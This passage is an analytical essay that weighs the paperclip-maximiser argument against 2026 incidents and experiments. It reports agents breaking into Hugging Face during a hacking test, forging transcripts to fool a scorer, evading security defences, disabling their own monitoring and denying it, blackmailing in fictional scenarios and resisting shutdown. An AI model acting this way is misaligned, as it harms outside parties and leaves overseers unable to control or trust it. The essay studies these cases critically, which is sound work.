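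Research on factual errors has also separated bias from variance. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared open models' word-by-word predictions with those of a stronger model. Variance accounted for 31 per cent of squared error in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49 per cent in one with 14 billion, which supports the claim that larger models can fail less predictably. But he also found that one invented fact tends to lead to another, so the errors within a single answer are linked.

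Errors are also correlated across models. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate. If people use one AI system to check another, it will often catch the other's random errors, but it will miss the errors they share.

Other researchers have measured the consistency of models' opinions and judgements, which is closer to the coherence that decision theorists discuss:

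- *Opinions.* *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) put the same questions to eight models ten times. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with itself 5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 21 per cent. Every model disagreed with itself less often than with the others.
- *Probabilities.* If a model thinks rain has a 50 per cent chance, and that a match has a 40 per cent chance of going ahead in rain and 90 per cent otherwise, it should give the match a 65 per cent chance overall. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed such totals by less than 2 percentage points on average.
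- *Preferences.* *Incoherent Values?* (2026) checked whether models' preferences stayed in order as researchers varied the options by degrees. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 did so in 58 per cent of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 41 per cent for the standard version without reasoning. Another statistical test of ordering got worse with reasoning.

The best recent models have fairly stable opinions and probability estimates, but agents still often succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. The single word "coherence" cannot describe both. Stable opinions make it harder to argue that everything a model does is noise, but they don't show that it has a long-term goal.

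### Erratic and powerful

These results give no basis for predicting whether a superintelligence would fail erratically. The models tested could not take over the world, and the questions they answered would not help them do so. The imitation optimisers had at most 5 million parameters, and the trends in larger models changed direction with the difficulty of the questions.

An incoherent AI could also be dangerous. One commenter on RobertM's post agreed that capable things are often less coherent in the survey's sense, and thought Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees. He added that a young civilisation of orcas would still rather live next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm was much more coherent. People have cleared forests, dammed rivers and changed the climate while disagreeing about almost everything, and they wiped out the dodo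 without planning to.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged this possibility in 2023. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, an agent that coherently applies 90 per cent of a capability of 10 has an effectiveness of 9, while one that coherently applies 30 per cent of a capability of 1,000 has an effectiveness of 300. The second agent is less coherent but about 33 times as effective.

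But erratic behaviour would make parts of the paperclip story less likely. The machine has to hide its intentions, prepare for resistance and follow its plan to the end. A system that often lost track of what it was doing would probably reveal its intentions. Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it acted against us.

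Developers will try to make erratic systems more reliable, because customers want agents that can work for days without losing track of the job. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce incoherence, as averaging did. But averaging removed variance without reducing bias. If developers teach agents to notice and correct their own slips, the agents will become more useful, and a larger share of their remaining failures will be systematic.

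## What recent incidents and experiments show

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The break-in shows far more than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does about how a system behaves when it cannot finish its task and can get more resources without permission.

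Such conduct is a mistake if the system did not recognise that people would object, a knowing violation if it recognised this and went ahead, and hostile if it also worked around their efforts to stop it. The best evidence of what the system recognised is usually its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, although this can leave out things that influenced it.

### The test and the break-in

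The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. In some tasks the weakness does not lead to the flag, so no honest solution exists. There were 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

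OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Afterwards it let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research study what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

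The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published before it knew whose agents had attacked it, reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI later established that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

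### What the agents were after

The incident at first looked like a theft of test solutions. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had taken the solutions from Hugging Face's database.

According to METR's reading of the transcripts, however, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of starting to share messages, so they hardly needed to steal it. But some had found the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended weakness. They set out to fool this scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's computers would hold clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

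METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Most gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
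| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifications, which METR did not have time to check closely, suggest that the agents were trying to pass the test and that many also sought access in general, with no definite use in mind. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new.

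The agents resembled Bostrom's machine that keeps counting its million paperclips. Their goal was bounded and they already had what they needed to reach it, but they kept gathering information and access because they doubted that their success would be recognised. They were much less sure than the machine, though, because they thought the scorer would probably mark them as having failed.

Some agents also held back, in one case after an expected-utility calculation. The agent had planned to tamper with the scoring of its own task as it finished. It removed the tampering mechanism after estimating that tampering would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and carried perhaps a 20 per cent risk of spoiling its submission.

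### Survival or the task

Some of the agents' experiments could crash the agent that ran them or ruin its chance of passing. The agents organising these experiments looked for volunteers with little time left. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to run the experiment. Another agent had a very large budget left and at first worried about forfeiting its chance of passing. It then reasoned that this chance was probably near zero already, and that sacrifice was rational.

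Agents with a strong drive to survive would have been harder to recruit. The volunteers often believed they had already spoiled their own tasks by seeing the flag in a way the scorer would penalise. This fits the theory that survival is an instrumental goal, since an agent has no reason to keep running once running no longer helps it reach its goal. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help others. METR looked at how the agents shared work and noticed none that took the benefits while leaving the general research to the rest. OpenAI thinks the models learned to cooperate by training in teams, and that the habit spread to situations where nobody had asked for it.

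By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Reuters passage in which unnamed sources described notes that an agent had left "apparently for future versions of itself", explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. METR describes a milder example, in which the agent that started the main message board was running short of budget. When a newcomer with the same task and far more budget appeared, the agent shared its research and let the newcomer take over.

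An agent that briefs a successor is preserving its project rather than itself. That may not make the project any easier to stop, because the successor can continue it after the agent is switched off, whereas switching off an agent that only tries to keep itself running ends the project.

### What they appeared to know

Each agent had instructions to use only the intended weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail. METR searched samples of the transcripts and found that agents often described their own or other agents' conduct as unintended. It found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but said it was carrying on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

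OpenAI describes a case in which an agent was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. It was still keeping track of the rule against harming outsiders when it paused, but it then accepted permission from a source with no right to give it, as people in organisations also do. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of the incident. The other causes it lists are cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, and unauthorised communication.

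Some agents showed restraint. One obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and decided not to because of the ethical risk, although it went on using other stolen credentials. When an agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request data, another vetoed the message as social engineering. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But more than 90 per cent of the agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. None alerted a human, and METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering it in all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

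The agents aimed their deception mostly at machines. At least a fifth of them showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts to fool the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain forged entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to deceive people. In some of the clearest cases, agents attached bland, false descriptions to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face.

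Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's findings before publication, though METR stated that nothing important had been removed without disclosure.

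If the transcripts are a fair guide, most of the agents committed a knowing violation. Some were also hostile on a small scale. For example, when Hugging Face's defences rejected their connections, one agent kept trying others that might pass for a home internet user's. But the resistance was inconsistent. After Hugging Face finally locked the agents out on 13 July, one assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have understood the lockout and prepared for it. Others turned to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster.

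### Three readings of the incident

Newspapers called the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with that description in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it did so by cheating.

On Woodward's reading, the agents carried out an order too literally, like Wiener's bottle factory. He spoke on 22 July, a month before METR and OpenAI published the agents' reasoning, which doesn't support him. OpenAI had asked the agents to use one particular weakness in one program. They spent days trying to hide that they had broken this restriction, which shows that they understood it.

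Woodward's remark fits the agents' training better than it fits their instructions. Nobody told the agents to break the rules, but OpenAI reviewed the experimental model's training and found tasks that had rewarded them for doing so. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over one of the training runs behind the model.

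Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" for conduct that went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not think the model had developed malicious goals, but he also rejected the idea that it had simply obeyed, because hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

The later evidence fits Hobbhahn's reading best. METR found no sign that the agents hated Hugging Face or wanted to rule anyone. But his reading should also include that the agents' goals shifted as they worked. One remarked in its chain of thought that it had started with a hacking exercise and had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The goal of helping the group was not malicious, but OpenAI had not given it to the agents.

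In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames OpenAI, calling its experiments reckless and its behaviour negligent. In his view, the company took an ordinary technology, removed its restrictions and released many agents into a poorly secured environment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He attributes the company's conduct to its belief that it is racing to build superintelligence, which he thinks nobody knows how to build.

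Newport's charge does not depend on his view of superintelligence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue. Another team had seen an agent use such a board in late May. OpenAI also had software for monitoring chains of thought but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

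In OpenAI's defence, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that the testing was "totally normal" and that companies had done the same for years. This shows that OpenAI was not unusually careless, but an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care. Whether the company was reckless as well as negligent depends on who understood what. The staff who saw the alert in June knew that agents were communicating without permission. OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for its response in July did not understand how much this mattered. If so, their conduct is better described as negligent than reckless.

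The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if it is done knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Legally, what matters is whether the company knew, and it did not learn of the attack until a week after it began. Many of the agents knew the attack was unauthorised, but agents cannot be prosecuted.

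### How far the break-in supports the argument

The incident gives the most support to two premises of the paperclip argument, that a capable system may have the wrong goal and that gaining resources helps with a wide range of goals. OpenAI meant the test to measure its models' skill, but the agents worked towards passing it. The experimental model was among the most capable in the world, so Thorstad's objection that the known examples of wrong goals mostly involve very simple systems no longer holds.

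His objection about the size of the error still stands. Agents that would break into a company to pass a test would not necessarily disempower humanity to pass it. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The evidence on resources is strong but comes from an unusual task. The agents gathered passwords, internet access and control of other people's computers, and two-thirds of the sample sought such resources in general. But they were taking a hacking test, and hacking normally involves gathering passwords. An agent given an equally impossible accountancy task might have behaved the same way or given up.

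The evidence is mixed on whether the agents pursued their goal without limits. They kept going for days, but some refused to join and others spared Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI has since found that a model in ExploitGym can compromise outside infrastructure over 100 times less often when it has the standing instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A maximiser should not be so easy to restrain, although one that recognised a public setting might choose to behave better there.

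Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the tests about a week later. "Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident" warns against taking comfort from the limited damage, just as it would have been wrong to conclude that bombs were harmless if the first one at Pearl Harbor had landed on an empty part of a ship.

### Other incidents in 2026

Agents from companies other than OpenAI also misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat.

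Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

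Over-persistence would explain the monitor's removal. An agent that treats whatever slows it down as a fault to repair may remove a monitor for that reason, and if it believed it had permission, the removal was a mistake. The denial is harder to explain this way. The agent might have lost track of what it did over a long job, but it might also have known that the truth would be unwelcome, which would make the case a knowing violation.

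"Benign" is also an odd description, because it refers to the agent's motive and not to the danger. The only thing wrong with Russell's coffee robot is that it is too persistent. These two cases are most relevant to the premise about whether people could stop a system that had gone wrong, because people would first have to notice the problem.

Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that, in one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information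 to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam.

No single label covers these cases. An agent that sends a false tip because it thinks a real website is part of an exercise has made a mistake, however alarming the result. But if it sees a restriction and finds a way past it, it has done on a smaller scale what the agents did in July. Neither behaviour requires a long-term goal. In most of Anthropic's cases, as in the break-in, the system treated a barrier as part of the problem it had to solve.

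### Blackmail at a fictional company

Incidents are hard to interpret because many things happen at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, but the setting is artificial.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, the model manages email at an invented firm and has a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails show that an executive called Kyle is going to shut the model down and replace it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. The experimenters ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often it threatened to expose him.

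| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Lynch and colleagues then varied the two pressures on the models, the threat of replacement and the conflict with the firm's goal. With neither pressure, almost none of the models blackmailed anybody. Either pressure alone could lead to blackmail. Some models used it when the firm had changed direction but was not going to replace them, and others did so when the replacement would share their goal.

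That last result does not fit the usual account of instrumental convergence. A system that values survival only as a means should not resist handing over to a successor with the same goal, and the agent in the July incident did so readily. Something else must have contributed. Language models have been trained on many stories in which a threatened computer fights back, and the scenario practically prompts them to continue one.

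The experiment was also contrived. It put the affair and the deadline into a handful of emails and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 sometimes commented on whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that models behave worse when they think the situation is real. But the experimenters didn't control what the model believed, so the runs may have differed in other ways too. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

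Within the story, the conduct was hostile. The models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong, but chose it because it would defeat Kyle's attempt to remove them. The experiment is good evidence that a 2025 model could produce such a plan and carry it out in a scenario that steered it that way. It is much weaker evidence of how often a real assistant would have done so, since real offices seldom present a secret, a deadline and no alternatives at once.

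Researchers at Anthropic have since shown that training can change this kind of conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training had been about other people's problems. Training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories of AI systems that behaved well. The stories' effect somewhat supports the idea that models partly act out what they have read about AI systems.

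Kutasov and colleagues also trained the models on cases that resembled the test. This improved their scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. A model that never resorts to blackmail in the test scenario may therefore have learned to be honest, or it may only have learned to recognise the scenario.

The result is evidence against the idea that capable systems will turn to blackmail whatever their developers do. It also partly answers the worry that developers can't teach a system to refuse a takeover because they can never stage one, since lessons from one kind of situation carried over to a very different one. But a fictional office is still much closer to the training material than a real opportunity to seize power would be.

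### Switching off a model in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler experiment. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of easy mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could find and disable the small program that performed the shutdown.

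OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it. When it was told to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, and codex-mini, another OpenAI model, did so in 12 of 100.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. In their chains of thought, they talked about completing the problems, not about staying alive. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a sentence saying that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if the work was unfinished, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

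This argument is persuasive about o3. A system with a real drive to survive would not have given up that drive because of one clear sentence. o3's conduct was closer to a mistake about priorities than to defiance, at least in the runs where it had two instructions to reconcile. In the runs where it had no instruction to accept the shutdown, it did not clearly break any rule.

Ambiguous instructions do not fully explain the interference. Palisade later extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, with clearer, more forceful instructions. Some models still interfered with shutdown, one of them in up to 97 per cent of runs under certain wordings. Models tended to resist more when the prompt included a statement that they would never run again, which suggests that finishing the mathematics was not the only factor for some of them. They were also less likely to obey the instruction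 to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules. "Knowing violation" is a fair description of the behaviour of a model that reads an unambiguous order to allow the shutdown and disables it anyway.

The shutdown tests support only the claim that a system may resist interruption even if nobody programmed it to. The models did not gather resources, look beyond the next few problems, or act against the people who might switch them off, as Russell's coffee robot does.

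## Whether the cause is the machine or its institutions

Experiments on shutdown and blackmail test whether the danger comes from the machine itself. But people decide to build a system, judge it safe enough and connect it to the world, often while their rivals are doing the same. Some critics therefore think both sides in the argument over accidents and hostile agents are wrong to look for the cause in the machine. Krueger made part of this case when he complained that the word "accident" hides the pressures on developers.

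### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recommend what they call a structural perspective. They think that in many situations the risk would stay much the same even if one person behaved differently. Trying to prevent misuse by stopping a malicious person, or accidents by making engineers more careful, would then leave much of the risk in place. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so dangerous than which skier disturbed the snow.

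Their historical example is the First World War. European armies relied on railways with interlocking timetables, which forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause a war that arose largely from defensive decisions. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But if this interpretation is right, the harm was neither an accident nor misuse, because the trains ran as intended and most of the governments using them were trying to protect themselves.

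AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. A country deters attack by hiding enough missiles and submarines to strike back. If AI made them easy to find, a government that feared losing them might strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if every AI system worked perfectly and none took part in the fighting.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking how a technology changes people's incentives. Does it make competition look like a winner-takes-all race? Does it create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance?

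These questions also help to explain events that look like ordinary accidents. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision. Investigators found the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

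The Uber crash therefore had structural causes, but it was also partly an accident. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats structural risk as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the danger from AI is structural. One reader objected to calling the crash simply an accident, because the engineers had probably realised the car would be less safe. If so, the incentives led them to be reckless.

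This approach is weak because almost every disaster has incentives somewhere in its history. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the same problem in the claim that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and selfishness. If every bad decision counts as a failing, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. A useful structural explanation has to identify a particular incentive and predict what would happen without it. The explanation of the Uber crash does this, because engineers who didn't need to impress anyone would have had less reason to change the car's braking.

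### One catastrophe or many smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that an AI catastrophe would be sudden, and contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The paperclip maximiser is the standard example. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

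Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts the information they get. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

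In one hypothesis, a single superintelligence would reach into every part of society and become harder to stop with each resource it gained. In the accumulative hypothesis, many systems would each damage one area, and that damage would make other areas more fragile.

An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but not that it would be permanent, since economies recovered. The scenario also depends on someone launching the cyberattack, so it includes misuse as well as gradual decay.

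The accumulative hypothesis is an alternative to the paperclip story because it does not require a machine with its own goal. But the two can also combine. A society that relies on AI to run its power grid and can't agree on basic facts would struggle to switch off a runaway machine. Gradual harm could therefore help make the paperclip argument's fourth premise true, that the system could prevail.

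### When people do the planning

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe requires a machine that makes plans and understands how power would help it. A person could supply the planning and the understanding instead. Suppose a machine is superb at breaking into computers, running factories and writing propaganda, but has no plans of its own. Its owner tells it which rival to ruin, when to hide and what to do when officials become suspicious. Most of humanity could permanently lose control of its future to this owner, even though the machine never pursued anything beyond the tasks it was given.

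Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, worked in roughly this way. It was sophisticated and destructive, but people spent years planning the attack and gathered the intelligence for it. The same kind of planners could use a far more capable tool in many fields at once.

Defenders of the classic argument can reply that the owner and the machine together still have a goal, a plan and the means to carry it out, so the planning has only moved from the machine to the owner. But where the planning happens matters for prevention. An owner has to give instructions, buy computing power and recruit helpers, which leaves evidence for police and auditors to find. One person can also direct only a limited number of operations.

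The case for putting the danger from the machines' owners first assumed that machines would be able to do highly skilled work long before they could plan it. That now looks doubtful, since AI agents can already organise long projects among themselves. But machines that plan well would be more useful to a would-be dictator, so they would also increase the danger from their owners.

### Failing the early tests

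In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions would stop a paperclip maximiser long before it became powerful. Organisations do not hand important decisions to a system until it has worked well where mistakes matter less, and a system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail that test. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

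Like Pinker's argument, this one works well against a literal-minded machine, but not against one that understands what its testers want and behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of such deceptive alignment and note that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an important engineering problem, not a ticking time bomb. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, while the system has no comparable view of all their defences. Better AI should also make deception easier to detect.

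Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of the protection should lie outside the model. Companies can give an AI system only the permissions it needs, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence expect that to fail, so they concentrate on the systems' goals.

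This is a serious answer, but it depends on people using the safeguards they have, and OpenAI failed to do that before the Hugging Face break-in. The agents also did their damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important job. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the aftermath better, since people noticed the agents, shut them out and changed their procedures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because more observation would not tell us much about what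 governments will decide.

That is a reason to do the research, and it doesn't imply that the risk is small. Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), after that year's incidents. They presented their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

### Whether the story distracts from present harms

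Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power matter much more than runaway machines. Other critics say that talk of runaway machines makes these problems worse by drawing attention away from them. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

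Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the most careful version of the charge in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They do not want research on existential risk to stop, but they deny that the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments pass only so many laws each year, and academics can't study everything. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids for the same reason, although an asteroid could kill us.

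Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants considered those harms more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

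In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference close to the threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result. The study is good evidence about what readers think after seeing a few headlines, but Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about parliaments and research budgets.

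Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of distraction in politics and found little. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The following year he signed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risks, so legislators can evidently deal with both subjects, though not always at once. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that companies would be taking a risk if they frightened the public to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to demand more of it.

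The science fiction writer Ted Chiang saw a related problem with the idea that the story of an AI catastrophe is a deliberate ploy. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he wrote that if the story were meant as a distraction, Mark Zuckerberg ought to be telling it loudest, but he was fairly complacent about AI.

Since the incidents of 2026, fear of runaway machines has become, for at least some critics of the AI industry, an argument for controlling the companies that build them. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) treats reports of dangerous AI as a reason to regulate aggressively. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), which discusses the same reports, still objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides other important issues.

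All that remains of the charge is that some remedies conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of rules against publishing AI models openly, which might keep a dangerous system from spreading but would also make AI less transparent and could strengthen monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same conflict and prefer to spread access widely. The choice depends on how likely a runaway machine is, and neither side can settle that by accusing the other of changing the subject.

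### Corporations as paperclip maximisers

Chiang mainly criticised Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. He used to wonder why a machine clever enough to do this could not step back and ask whether it was a good idea, as most adults can. Then he realised that we are already surrounded by machines without this kind of insight, and "we just call them corporations". Their managers are capable of such insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He suggested that technology billionaires imagine an AI that will stop at nothing because that is how they ran their companies. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, describes a similar argument by another science fiction writer, Charles Stross.

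Organisations resemble a misaligned machine in one important respect. They can understand what is good for people and pursue something else, as the machine could. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of Facebook, where everyone knows that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Companies also lobby against rules that would restrain them, and they don't need to hate anybody to do so.

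But a company depends on people. It needs staff and paying customers, whereas a machine with its own factories could do without both. Employees can refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper, and a company can't copy its best engineer a thousand times overnight. Most companies are not maximisers either, since managers look after their own careers and departments work against each other. These weaknesses are part of the reason governments can fine companies or break them up, though governments often act late.

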